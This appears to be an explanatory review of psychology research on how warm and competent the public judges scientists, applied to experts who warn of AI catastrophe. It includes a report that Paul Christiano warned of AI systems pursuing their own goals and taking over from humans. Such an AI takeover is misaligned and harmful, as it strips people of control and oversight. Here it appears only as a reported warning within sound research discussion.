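# How warm and how competent scientists and technologists seem when they warn about AI catastrophe

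## The two judgements people make about a messenger

Social psychologists use the terms "warmth" and "competence" for two judgements that people make about one another. Warmth is how well-intentioned a person or group seems, and competence is how able they seem to carry out their intentions. These judgements matter for warnings because few listeners can check a technical claim themselves, so they have to decide how far to rely on the messenger, meaning the person or group they attribute the claim to.

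Warnings of AI catastrophe are public claims that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very large numbers of people. They come mostly from academic scientists, company researchers and the heads of AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano both gave such warnings at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto in November 2026. Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist and Nobel laureate, said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano, the main speaker, had earlier worked at OpenAI on a method of training AI models with people's ratings of their answers. He told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do today, and that anyone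 trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) also quotes him as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

Neither Hinton nor Christiano could show the audience an AI takeover, so listeners had to rely on their impressions of the speakers. Hinton admitted that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people, which may have made him seem candid. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. That could have made him seem more competent, because it suggested he knew what went on inside the company, but also less well-meaning, because it suggested he had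 a stake in it.

Surveys tend to find that the public rates scientists as more competent than warm. It would be useful to know whether people are less likely to believe a warning from someone they see as competent but cold.

### Intent and ability

Much of this research is based on the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). According to the model, people who meet a stranger or an unfamiliar group need to find out what the others' goals are towards them, which is the judgement of warmth, and how effectively the others will pursue those goals, which is the judgement of competence. Earlier psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as plain antipathy, on a single scale from good to bad. Fiske and colleagues expected many groups to be rated high on one judgement and low on the other, and each combination to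 go with its own emotion.

People admire groups that they see as both warm and competent, usually their own group, its allies and the mainstream of their society. They pity groups that seem warm but incompetent, such as elderly or disabled people, who appear to mean well and to be badly off through no fault of their own. They envy groups that seem competent but cold, such as the rich, respecting their abilities but resenting them for having those abilities. They feel contempt for groups that seem neither warm nor competent, such as welfare recipients in the United States, whom they see as living off everyone else and responsible for their own position.

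The model also explains how a group ends up in one of these positions. Status predicts competence, because people tend to assume that those with prestigious jobs and money got them through ability. Fiske and colleagues point out that a resentful public could just as well have decided that people at the top were lucky or dishonest, and actually stupid. Competition predicts low warmth. If a group's gains seem to leave other people with less money or power, those people infer that the group does not mean them well. On this account, the head of an AI company would look competent to nearly everyone, and cold to anyone who expects to lose work or influence to AI.

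### The 2002 test

To test the model, Fiske and colleagues surveyed nine American samples. In the first study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 social groups from 1 to 5 on words for competence, including "competent", "confident" and "intelligent", and words for warmth, which were "tolerant", "warm", "good natured" and "sincere". Other questions measured status (jobs, economic success, education) and competition, for instance whether resources that go to the group take resources away from "people like me". The researchers asked raters for society's view of each group, not their own.

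The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups items with similar scores. In both samples, Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists, businesswomen, Black professionals and northerners clustered together, rated as more competent than warm. About half of the 23 groups were consistently seen as either more competent than warm or more warm than competent.

A second study, with 148 students, addressed some objections to the first. This time pilot participants supplied the list of groups, which included some that the raters themselves belonged to. The researchers also dropped the words "competitive" and "independent" from the competence scale, because they overlapped with the questions on competition. The list did not include scientists, but the closest groups, "professionals" and "educated people", were in the same cluster as the rich, which averaged 4.29 for competence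 and 3.23 for warmth. Five shorter surveys, of people ranging from Colorado students to retirees in Florida and Illinois, found a similar pattern for six groups.

The evidence that high status makes a group seem competent is much firmer than the evidence that competition makes it seem cold. Across groups, the correlation between status and competence was .97 to .98 in every study, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the correlation between competition and warmth ranged from −.53 to −.69. Within each rater's own answers, the correlation between competition and warmth was weaker, at −.22 for students and −.11 for other adults in the first study. Fiske and colleagues suspected that some raters had hurried through that study's 598 questions, but the correlations in the later studies were still only −.31 and −.36. This weaker link between competition and warmth is the one that would explain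 distrust of AI companies.

For the emotions, 55 students, 50 of them women, rated how far society's view of each group makes people feel admiring, envious, pitying, contemptuous and so on. Fiske and colleagues reported these averages, again on a scale from 1 to 5:

| How society sees the group | Examples | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and warm | middle class, students | 2.72 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
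| Competent, not warm | rich people, professionals | 2.82 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Warm, not competent | elderly people, disabled people | 2.29 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
| Neither | poor people, homeless people | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 2.50 |

Most of this fits the theory, although the groups at the bottom drew more pity than contempt, which nobody had predicted. In the second row, which is the most relevant to scientists, groups that society sees as competent but cold drew at least as much admiration as the mainstream groups, as well as envy. So a public that sees scientists this way doesn't necessarily dislike them.

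A warmth score of 3.23 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so "cold" may seem the wrong word for it. Fiske and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that the competent-but-cold groups scored significantly lower on warmth than the high-warmth groups in all nine comparisons. That is fair, but it makes "cold" a relative term, and a headline saying that people find a profession "cold" may rest on a middling rating.

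Another limit is that the instructions asked participants how society sees each group. Someone who reports that society finds professionals cold may not personally find them cold, and it is presumably the listener's own opinion that affects whether they believe a warning. The results are also correlations, and Fiske and colleagues allow that the causation might run the other way, with a group's real or perceived traits earning it its place in society.

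### Morality and friendliness

The warmth scale in the second of the 2002 studies had six words, including "friendly" and "trustworthy", but a person can be one without being the other. Suppose a politician remembers everybody's name and asks after their children, but lies about where the money went. An honest rater would mark him high on "friendly" and low on "trustworthy", so his average score would be a poor measure of how warm he seems.

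Researchers who said they were measuring warmth did not all measure the same traits. Goodwin's *Moral Character in Person Perception* (2015) lists one study that used sociability alone and another that combined morality, trustworthiness, sincerity, kindness and friendliness. Fiske's review *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006) put all of these traits under warmth, on the grounds that they concern perceived intent.

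The case for splitting warmth is that the parts come apart in real life and in the data. Koch, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2020), in *Social evaluation*, give the example of a con artist whose friendly manner makes it easier to deceive people, and of a close friend whose criticism is brutal but useful. They also describe surveys in which people rated the virtues of groups they belonged to. Three separate factors, for competence, friendliness and morality, fitted the answers better than two factors or one. Morality here covers honesty, fairness and trustworthiness, and friendliness covers being sociable and caring. (Many papers call the friendly part "sociability", and some confusingly call it "warmth".)

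In a series of experiments reported in *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016) found that people see friendliness and competence as good qualities only in a moral person, but see a moral trait as good whatever the person's other moral traits are. This fits the politician rather well, since his charm and intelligence don't redeem him but help him get away with things. If the result carries over to warnings, competence can also count against a scientist whom people suspect of dishonesty, because a clever person can mislead them more effectively than a stupid one.

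Competence also has two parts, both needed to get ahead: ability (skill and intelligence) and assertiveness (confidence and drive). The 2002 scales included words for both. A speaker who sounds very sure of a forecast is being assertive, but may not be good at forecasting.

By the late 2010s there were at least five theories of these judgements, with different names for similar things. Their proponents, Fiske among them, met for a week to compare the theories and then wrote several papers together. The main one, *Navigating the Social World* by Abele, Ellemers and colleagues (online 2020, print 2021), proposed two broad dimensions with two parts each. The "vertical" dimension, for getting ahead, covers competence and similar qualities, and is divided into ability and assertiveness. The "horizontal" dimension, for getting along, covers warmth and similar qualities, and is divided into morality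 and friendliness. Researchers could measure the parts separately or together, depending on their question. A companion chapter by Koch and colleagues set out which theory suits which situation, such as judging one person, one's own group or forty groups at once.

Four of the five theories endorsed the scheme. Supporters of the fifth, the agency-beliefs-communion model, wanted the vertical dimension to include status and power, and wanted a separate dimension for a group's beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Their reason was that, in their studies, people saw groups as warmer when the groups resembled them in status and beliefs. Raters in the United States, Germany, India and South Africa therefore agreed fairly well about which groups were powerful and which were progressive, but disagreed more about which were warm. Abele and colleagues accept that people generally agree more about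 competence than about warmth, because titles and achievements are visible to everyone. An average warmth score for AI scientists could thus hide public disagreement about them.

### Warmth and trustworthiness

Warmth and trustworthiness are different, but some scales mix them. When "trustworthy" is one of the six words in a warmth scale, people who score high on warmth will also tend to score high on trust, partly because raters are answering the same question twice.

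But people can find a messenger cold and still think them honest, as when a patient dislikes a surgeon's manner but believes the diagnosis. Trustworthiness belongs to the moral part of warmth, which is distinct from friendliness. Landy and colleagues note that persuasion research drew a similar distinction between trustworthy and attractive sources as early as 1958. In studies that measured both parts of warmth for scientists, morality predicted trust better than friendliness did.

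A low warmth score for AI scientists could therefore mean that people find them aloof, or that people suspect them of exaggerating for money, status or an agenda, which researchers call perceived self-interest. That suspicion gives listeners an obvious reason to discount a warning of catastrophe, while aloofness alone does not seem to.

A messenger's honesty is not enough reason to believe them, since an honest person can be wrong. Koch and colleagues describe a field study in which workers rated their supervisors. Workers always liked warmer supervisors more, but they also liked more competent supervisors more when their own results depended on that competence. Someone deciding whether to worry about AI depends on the messenger being right in a somewhat similar way, so competence might count for more here than it does in choosing friends, though this is a guess from a rather different setting.

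### Groups and individuals

The 2002 surveys covered only groups. People rely on a group stereotype when they know little about someone beyond a label, so it should be a reasonable guide to how they respond to an unnamed "AI scientist" in a news report. It should be a less reliable guide to how they respond to a well-known scientist such as Hinton.

Part of the difficulty is that any real speaker has several labels. In earlier surveys by Fiske and colleagues, Black Americans as a group scored in the middle on both warmth and competence. When the researchers asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, the professionals scored as competent but less warm, and the poor scored low on competence. The general label had averaged two quite different stereotypes. The label "scientists" could easily hide similar differences. Reports of the Toronto lectures described Christiano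 as formerly of OpenAI, as one of the world's top AI experts and as an OpenAI board member. Each description put him in a different group, and he may well have seemed more disinterested in some than in others.

How people are asked also matters. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, recount an earlier finding that Americans rate nurses and doctors similarly high on numerical scales of warmth and competence. When they use their own words, though, they mostly describe nurses in terms of warmth and doctors in terms of competence. A judgement also predicts people's overall opinion of a group better when it concerns a trait that tends to come to mind about that group. If hardly anyone thinks about warmth when they think about scientists, a low warmth score may do scientists little harm.

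Once people know something about a particular person, they may see that person as warm and competent, as neither, or as one without the other. In-Mind's article *Social Judgment* gives the example of Barack Obama and John McCain, either of whom a voter might see in any of these ways, depending on the voter's experience of him. Impressions of an individual can also change. Krakovsky's *Mixed Impressions* describes a competent politician who seems cold but wins voters over by showing a warmer side.

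A 2019 study by Abele and Hauke, which Koch and colleagues summarise, comes closest to testing this with well-known people. Participants rated either a friend or a celebrity from politics or show business, and said how highly they thought of that person. Esteem correlated strongly with morality, friendliness and ability, but not with assertiveness. People therefore seem to judge a famous individual on the same qualities as a group, though their ratings depend on what they believe about that individual. However, the participants picked their own celebrities, and thinking highly of a politician or an actor is quite different from believing a scientist who says that AI may kill a great many people.

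## Rating studies of scientists as a group

People who call scientists "competent but cold" are often relying on Fiske and Dupree (2014), *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*. Fiske and colleagues' 2002 surveys did not ask about scientists. The 2014 paper reports one survey about American jobs in general and another about climate scientists, and their results differ somewhat.

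### The 2014 survey of jobs

Fiske and Dupree asked one group of people online to name common American occupations and kept the 42 named most often, according to SciCommBites' *Scientists Are Respected but Not Trusted*, a student-written summary of the paper. Another group rated each job for warmth, competence and the emotions that go with it. As in 2002, the raters gave what they thought was American society's view.

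People rated scientists and researchers, like engineers, accountants, lawyers and chief executives, as highly competent but low in warmth. ABA Journal's *How are lawyers viewed by the public?* reports that lawyers had the lowest warmth rating of these. Most people who warn the public about AI catastrophe have one of the other jobs in this group. People felt admiration for this group, but also envy and resentment, as the stereotype content model predicts.

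Doctors and nurses were rated highest on both warmth and competence. Teachers and professors also seemed warm and competent, though less so, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication II* (2014), which summarises a talk Fiske gave in 2013. *They never appear on TV and if they have* (Rödder, Guenther and Joubert, 2025) lists professors among the cold jobs, but the accounts by the Academy and SciCommBites both place them among the warm ones. Since many professors are scientists, people seem to rate the same individuals differently depending on the job title.

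The Academy's summary describes the job ratings as pilot data, so small differences between neighbouring jobs probably mean little. Fiske was more worried about the envy. She described experiments in which electrodes on people's facial muscles showed that they often smiled at the misfortunes of someone from an envied group, such as a man in an Armani suit splashed by a taxi. It is unclear whether people would enjoy a scientist's misfortunes in the same way, since the suit presumably makes them think of money rather than research.

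### The motives people suspect

For the second survey, Fiske and Dupree asked a further group of adults how far they agreed with statements about the motives of climate scientists. Some of the statements were unflattering. Climate scientists might:

- slant their research to get funding
- lie with statistics
- make a simple story complicated
- feel superior to people who aren't scientists
- pursue a liberal agenda
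- want to provoke and hurt big corporations

Others were motives that would earn trust, such as educating the public, preserving the environment and saving humanity.

Distrust was mild, averaging 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. SciCommBites reports that the wish for research money was the only suspicious motive to score above the midpoint of 3, and that participants strongly trusted the public-spirited motives. Fiske called the suspicion about funding "our Achilles heel". Vice's *Why Don’t Americans Trust Scientists?* mistook the 2.16 for a trust score and so reported the opposite of what the survey found.

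The mistake is understandable because Fiske and Dupree write that scientists have earned respect but "not necessarily their trust", a few lines after writing that distrust of climate scientists is low. The first statement rests mainly on the job ratings, which treat trustworthiness as a part of warmth, so a job rated low in warmth is rated less trustworthy almost by definition. The second rests on questions about motives, which measure suspicion of scientists more directly. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust — and Narrative* quotes Fiske's remark at the 2013 meeting that "Our intentions are not necessarily trusted", which is about right for both surveys.

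A minority can also be very suspicious even when the average is 2.16. Pew Research Center's *Conservative Republicans especially skeptical of climate scientists’ research and understanding* (2016) describes conservative Republicans as among the most doubtful about what motivates climate research. Ghasemi, Kerr and colleagues (2025) found a broadly similar pattern across 68 countries. Trust in climate scientists was moderately high on average but slightly lower than trust in scientists in general, and this gap was larger among people on the political right.

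People seem to want to know about motives even when they aren't hostile. At the same 2013 meeting, Bill Hallman, a researcher at Rutgers University, described interviews with about 30 people about animal cloning. When interviewees were asked what else they would like to know, the most common question was who was doing the research, followed by where and why, while how cloning works ranked eighth.

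The suspicion about money probably matters most for warnings about AI. A climate scientist's supposed reward is a grant, but a researcher at an AI company may have a large salary and shares, and Fiske and Dupree did not ask about anyone in that position. On the other hand, "saving humanity" was among the motives people trusted, and people who warn of AI catastrophe claim roughly that motive.

### Scientists and immoral acts

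*The Immoral Landscape?* (Rutjens and Heine, 2016) tested whether people associate scientists with immorality, a harsher judgment than a low warmth score. It reports ten online studies with 2,328 American adults. Rutjens and Heine suspected that people might make this association without saying so when asked directly, so they borrowed an indirect method.

Each participant read about a man who had done something wrong. In one version, he had killed five homeless people and buried them in his basement. The participant then chose whether it was more probable that the man was a sports fan, or that he was a sports fan and a scientist. Choosing the second is an error, known as the conjunction fallacy, because every sports fan who is a scientist is also a sports fan. People make this error when the added detail seems to fit the story, so the share who make it is a rough measure of how well people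 think "scientist" fits "serial killer". For other participants, the question replaced "scientist" with "atheist" or with a comparison group such as Muslims, Christians, teachers or lawyers.

These are the percentages who made the error:

| What the man did | Scientists | Comparison groups | Atheists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial murder | 34.8 | 17.3 | 62.0 |
| Serial murder (repeat study) | 30.4 | 14.4 | 33.3 |
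| Consensual incest | 25.4 | 6.1 | 60.5 |
| Sex with a dead animal | 64.2 | 18.0 | 42.9 |
| Sex with a dead animal (repeat study) | 47.4 | 23.2 | 51.3 |
| Cheating at cards | 3.4 | 4.6 | 34.1 |
| Mocking an obese woman and kicking a dog | 6.1 | 9.6 | 51.4 |

Participants readily associated scientists with grotesque acts, but rarely with cheating or bullying. Rutjens and Heine explain this with moral foundations theory, which separates values that hold a group together (loyalty, respect for authority, purity) from values that protect individuals (care and fairness). In their view, people expect scientists to disregard the group values, especially purity, but not to be unfair or unkind. In another study, participants answered a questionnaire about moral values as they thought a man called John would. They expected John to care less about loyalty, authority and purity when he was a scientist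 than when he was a sports fan, but just as much about harm and fairness.

The cheating result is the most relevant to perceived self-interest. If people generally thought that scientists manipulate their results for money, a card cheat should have reminded some of them of a scientist, but only 3.4% made the error.

Rutjens and Heine also asked 111 people to rate different groups directly, using sliders from 0 to 100. Scientists averaged 46 for "cold", compared with 33 for a regular person and 64 for a lawyer. For "trustworthy", scientists averaged 72, a regular person 57 and a lawyer 39. For "a cheat", the averages were 17, 34 and 55 in the same order. These raters saw scientists as colder but more honest than ordinary people, and lawyers as colder still and less honest than either. Fiske and Dupree's survey had put lawyers and scientists in the same "competent but cold" cluster, which evidently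 covers jobs that people trust to very different degrees.

In the last study, 226 people judged that scientists, more than atheists, religious people or regular people, value knowledge and curiosity above doing the right thing. They also liked scientists best of the four groups. They thought scientists less likely than regular people or atheists to be bad, but somewhat more likely to be dangerous. Rutjens and Heine conclude that people see scientists as amoral, meaning that the pursuit of knowledge may make them lose sight of what is right. Someone who sees scientists this way might find it easy to believe a warning that they are building dangerous AI, without thinking any better of the scientist who gives it.

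The association between scientists and serial murder should be interpreted cautiously. Rutjens and Heine themselves suggest that the method may pick up how varied a group seems rather than what its typical member is like. People may think of scientists as mostly respectable, with a few lunatics at the edge, and a bizarre crime may bring those few to mind. Participants also linked Christians with serial murder relatively strongly, which nobody had predicted and which fits this explanation. When asked directly, the people who made the error had only slightly worse opinions of scientists (the correlations with the relevant ratings were between .15 and .21).

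### How the question and the employer change the answer

In some earlier surveys, people rated scientists as honest, while in others they thought scientists capable of incest. Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022), in *The (im-)moral scientist?*, examined how much of this conflict came from how researchers measure morality and how much from the kind of scientist raters have in mind. They surveyed 140 students in Amsterdam and 247 American adults in 2018.

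The students rated a typical scientist, an atheist and a religious person. Then half rated a university scientist, and the other half rated a scientist in the pharmaceutical industry. The Americans rated either a typical scientist or a typical novelist, followed by famous examples, and all of them also rated a typical citizen. The scale ran from 1 to 7. For friendliness, the students rated "likeable", "warm" and "friendly", while the Americans rated only "warm".

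| Person rated | Raters | Morality | Friendliness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical scientist | Students | 5.10 | 4.54 | 5.83 |
| University scientist | Students | 5.74 | 5.38 | 6.20 |
| Drug-industry scientist | Students | 4.12 | 4.42 | 5.93 |
| Typical scientist | Americans | 5.30 | 4.07 | 6.35 |
| Typical novelist | Americans | 4.96 | 4.83 | 5.96 |
| Typical citizen | Americans | 4.93 | 5.03 | 5.13 |
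| First scientist who came to mind | Americans | 5.60 | 4.90 | 6.46 |

The employer made a large difference. The drug-industry scientist scored 1.62 points lower than the university scientist for morality and 0.96 lower for friendliness, but only 0.27 lower for competence. People seem to think a company scientist is about as able as an academic but much less honest. Rutjens and colleagues varied only the employer, so this isn't quite a test of public against private funding, since a university scientist may be funded by company grants. They also caution that the drug industry may not represent other industries, but at least some of this probably applies to researchers at AI companies.

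The typical scientist scored about midway between the two on morality, but much closer to the drug-industry scientist on friendliness. Rutjens and colleagues suggest that when people hear "scientist" they may picture someone who works for profit.

The results also depended on what people were asked to rate. The Americans rated the typical scientist as more "moral" than the typical citizen, but as caring less about harm (4.21 against 5.09) and fairness (4.71 against 5.23). This partly contradicts the 2016 studies, in which scientists seemed as caring and fair as anyone else, though those studies compared them with a sports fan. It seems that people can consider scientists moral and still doubt that they care much when somebody gets hurt, which would be a disadvantage for a scientist warning that a great many people may die.

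The ratings also varied with raters' beliefs about science. Americans who accepted that humans are changing the climate rated scientists as warmer and more competent, and those who accepted evolution rated them as more moral. People may believe scientists because they think well of them, or think well of scientists who agree with them, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

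*Stereotypes and social evaluations of scientists are related to different antecedents* (Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) offers a further reason why the findings clash. It separates people's image of a scientist, for instance as a white man, from their ratings of scientists' traits, such as competent or cold. In two studies with a total of 1,091 participants, the images and the trait ratings correlated only slightly. Religious people were more likely to hold the stereotyped image, whereas people on the political right gave lower trait ratings. People who rated scientists' traits more favorably also trusted scientists more. The images were more closely related to interest in becoming a scientist, since people who didn't fit the image found the career less appealing. So how common an image of scientists is, in films or in people's minds, is weak evidence about whether the public trusts them.

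### The 68-country survey

Most of these samples were small, and nearly all were American. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They used translations of the same questionnaire in every country and weighted the answers by age, gender and education. They defined "scientist" for respondents and asked for their own opinion of most scientists, so it is clear whose views the ratings represent.

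Twelve questions covered four parts of trustworthiness, with three questions each. Respondents placed scientists between opposites such as "very dishonest" and "very honest", or "not concerned about people's well-being" and "very concerned", as *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* sets out. Integrity here is close to morality. Benevolence, meaning concern for other people, is close to the caring side of friendliness, although nobody asked whether scientists were likeable or good company. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were:

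| Part of trustworthiness | Average | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, 5% unqualified |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% thought most scientists honest, 11% dishonest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% thought most scientists concerned about people's well-being, 15% unconcerned |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% thought scientists pay attention to others' views |

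Overall trust averaged 3.62 and was not low in any country. Cologna and colleagues advise some caution in comparing countries because their statistical checks did not show that the scale works the same way everywhere. The order of the four parts is more useful here. It agrees with German surveys from 2019 and 2020, described in *An anchor in troubled times*, in which respondents considered possible reasons for trusting scientists. In 2020, 71% agreed that scientists are experts, 64% that they work according to rules and standards, and 45% that they do research in the public interest.

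Around three in ten respondents chose the midpoint when rating scientists' honesty and their concern about well-being, compared with 16% for competence. Much of the gap between warmth and competence ratings therefore comes from people with no strong view of scientists' intentions, and relatively little from people who think scientists are dishonest.

The fieldwork is now more than three years old, and opinion was already changing then, at least in the United States. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973. More than 80% still had at least some confidence in 2024, but the share with "a great deal" had dropped sharply in 2022. The article also cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans confident that scientists act in the public's interest fell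 from 87% in 2020 to 73% in 2023. That question is about intentions, so the drop is a loss of perceived warmth, though it seems to be part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions.

### How cold is "cold"?

"Competent but cold" could mean that scientists' warmth score is low, or only that it is lower than some other score. The averages clearly favour the second reading. Americans in 2018 gave the typical scientist 4.07 for warmth, almost exactly the midpoint, and the Amsterdam students gave 4.54 for friendliness. Scientists scored 46 out of 100 on the slider for "cold", and their 68-country average for benevolence was above the midpoint. Fiske and Dupree's "low" described scientists' position on a chart of 42 jobs, many of which people consider very warm.

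In the American ratings, scientists scored 2.28 points lower for warmth than for competence. Almost any score would look low next to their competence score of 6.35 out of 7, so a comparison with other people is more informative. The typical citizen scored 5.03 for warmth, about a point more than the typical scientist, and novelists also scored higher than scientists. Scientists do seem colder than average, but only in friendliness and perhaps in how much they care about others. The typical scientist was rated more moral, more trustworthy and less of a cheat than the ordinary person.

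If that is right, people's general view of scientists gives them little reason to think a scientist's warning is dishonest. The main reason for doubt is the drug-industry ratings, which dropped most in morality, the part of warmth that matters most for a warning.

Even a good survey of this kind can't show whom the raters had in mind. Of the Americans who tried to name three prominent scientists, only 54% succeeded, and the most common names were Albert Einstein, Stephen Hawking and Marie Curie. Rödder and colleagues asked 2,000 people in Germany and South Africa to name up to three living scientists in their country who regularly appear in the media, and most gave no name. People rating "scientists" may therefore be thinking of a famous dead physicist, or of nobody in particular. People also rated the first scientist who came to mind 0.83 points higher for warmth than the typical one, so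 a familiar scientist may start out seeming warmer than one identified only by job title.

These participants also did not hear a scientist make a claim, ask for anything or say anything frightening. Someone who gives scientists 5 out of 7 for honesty on a questionnaire might still dismiss one who warns that AI could kill everybody.

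## Ratings field by field, and which judgement predicts trust

Asking people to rate particular kinds of scientist can help show whom they have in mind when they rate "scientists". Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2022), in *Social evaluations of scientific occupations*, collected such ratings from 1,441 people in four studies, two in the UK and two in the US. Two years later the same researchers published a larger study of which ratings go with trust. Neither paper included AI scientists, but both included computer scientists and data scientists, probably the nearest occupations on their lists.

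### Computing as a separate cluster

To avoid choosing the occupations themselves, the researchers asked 300 British people to list every scientific occupation they could think of in five minutes. Thirty-five occupations came up more than 15 times, most often chemists, biologists and physicists. When 303 Americans did the same, they produced almost the same list. Another 411 British and 427 American participants then each rated six randomly chosen occupations.

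In the British ratings, competence meant "competent", "intelligent" and "skilled", friendliness meant "likable", "warm" and "friendly", and morality meant "honest", "sincere" and "trustworthy". On a scale from 1 to 7, the occupations averaged 5.88 for competence, 5.20 for morality and 4.61 for friendliness, the same order as in the ratings of scientists in general.

A cluster analysis put the computing occupations in a separate group. Raters saw people in these occupations as about as competent as the average scientist, but less friendly. Wildlife scientists seemed the friendliest and most moral, while physicists, mathematicians and biomedical scientists seemed the most competent. The analysis grouped the word "scientist" with physics and mathematics, and "researcher" with occupations that seemed less competent. Calling someone an "AI scientist" rather than an "AI researcher" might therefore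 create a slightly different first impression.

The British data gave six clusters and the American data five, and Gligorić and colleagues warn that the number depends partly on the method of analysis. But the computing cluster appeared in both countries, so it is probably not an artifact of the method.

Participants also rated how good an example of a scientist each occupation was. Across occupations, these ratings correlated .88 with competence, and friendliness and morality added nothing to the prediction once competence was included.

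The paper ends by suggesting that a data scientist who speaks to the public about climate change might gain most from a message that makes them seem warmer, and a social scientist from one that stresses competence. This assumes that raising a messenger's lower rating makes people rely on them more, which the 2022 studies did not test.

### The 2024 study

Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 Americans about 45 occupations, from agronomists to zoologists. Each participant rated four occupations chosen at random, so each occupation had roughly 250 raters. The researchers used four scales with five pairs of opposites each, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent" for competence, "unconfident" and "confident" for assertiveness, "unfair" and "fair" for morality, and "uncaring" and "caring" for friendliness, which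 they call "warmth".

The researchers measured trust with a single question, "How much do you trust" scientists of that kind, answered from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In pilot studies, answers to this question correlated strongly (about .74) with answers to a four-question scale.

The participants then did a task meant to come closer to measuring behaviour. They imagined that they alone would decide what to do about a pressing and complex problem affecting everybody in their country. They divided 100 points according to how strongly they would value input from seven parties: the scientists in question, politicians, community leaders, citizens, friends, family and themselves. Scientists received the most, 25.5 points on average, followed by citizens with 18.1. Politicians received 7.5, slightly less than friends.

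These are the averages for six of the occupations. The last row is the plain average over all 45.

| Occupation | Competence | Morality | Friendliness | Trust | Influence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | 6.26 | 5.24 | 4.08 | 5.05 | 24.9 |
| Data scientist | 6.13 | 5.34 | 4.24 | 5.02 | 32.0 |
| Physicist | 6.34 | 5.45 | 4.29 | 5.33 | 28.6 |
| Climatologist | 5.77 | 5.44 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 28.3 |
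| Psychologist | 5.76 | 5.56 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 22.6 |
| Zoologist | 6.00 | 5.93 | 6.09 | 5.48 | 21.7 |
| All 45 occupations | 6.03 | 5.47 | 4.87 | 5.14 | 25.5 |

Only economists seemed less friendly than computer scientists. On morality, computer scientists ranked fourth from the bottom, above political scientists, economists and food scientists, but still scored well above the midpoint of 4. They did better on competence than in 2022, ranking tenth of 45. On trust they were a little below average, about level with climatologists.

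People see computer scientists as cold, even compared with other scientists, but mainly because they seem unfriendly. Their friendliness score was 0.79 below the average for all 45 occupations, while their morality score was only 0.23 below.

Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2023) presented these ratings in a conference poster in March 2023, so participants must have given them either before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 or within a few months of its release. Many may have pictured a computer scientist as someone who writes software or fixes networks, with no connection to AI.

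### How much each judgement counts

Gligorić and colleagues used a regression to estimate how closely each of the four judgements is related to trust when the other three stay the same. For example, if two people think climatologists are equally competent, assertive and friendly, but one thinks they are more moral, the regression estimates how much more that person is likely to trust them. It measures everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, so the four judgements can be compared.

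| Judgement | Link with trust | Link with influence |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | .44 | .14 |
| Competence | .19 | .10 |
| Friendliness | .08 | .01 |
| Assertiveness | .05 | .08 |

Morality was easily the best predictor of trust, followed by competence. Friendliness and assertiveness were far behind. The order was similar for influence, but the links were weaker, and the link with friendliness was too small to distinguish from zero.

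The morality scale included the word "trustworthy", which overlaps with the trust question, but the researchers found the same pattern when they left that word out.

The study also shows why it helps to split warmth into narrower judgements. The researchers compared two ways of grouping the 20 pairs of opposites, one with four separate judgements and one with two broad ones, warmth and general ability. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the four judgements scored .95 and the two scored .75, which is poor. When the researchers ran the trust analysis with the two broad judgements, both predicted trust. Nearly all of the link between warmth and trust came from morality, but a reader who saw only the two-judgement result would conclude that scientists need to be warmer.

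Fiske and Dupree suggested in 2014 that a lack of warmth might reduce trust in scientists. The 2024 results support this if "warmth" means honesty and fairness, but offer little support if "warmth" means being pleasant.

The four judgements together accounted for 44% of the variation in trust but only 9% of the variation in influence. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since people rated scientists' traits and their own trust in them on seven-point scales, and someone who gives high ratings on one scale will tend to do so on others. People may also have shared out points for reasons unrelated to the scientists, such as being close to their family. Deciding whether to act on a warning is arguably more like sharing out points than filling in a trust scale. If so, a scientist's image matters less to whether people heed a warning than the trust results alone suggest.

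Competence and morality also seem to affect an expert's influence somewhat differently. Trust accounted for 73% of the link between morality and influence, but only 42% of the link between competence and influence. People may well give weight to an expert's advice because they see the expert as competent, without trusting the expert much more.

### Psychologists and computer scientists

Participants rated psychologists as much friendlier than computer scientists (5.48 against 4.08) but trusted them slightly less (4.89 against 5.05), so seeming much friendlier is evidently not enough to make a field more trusted.

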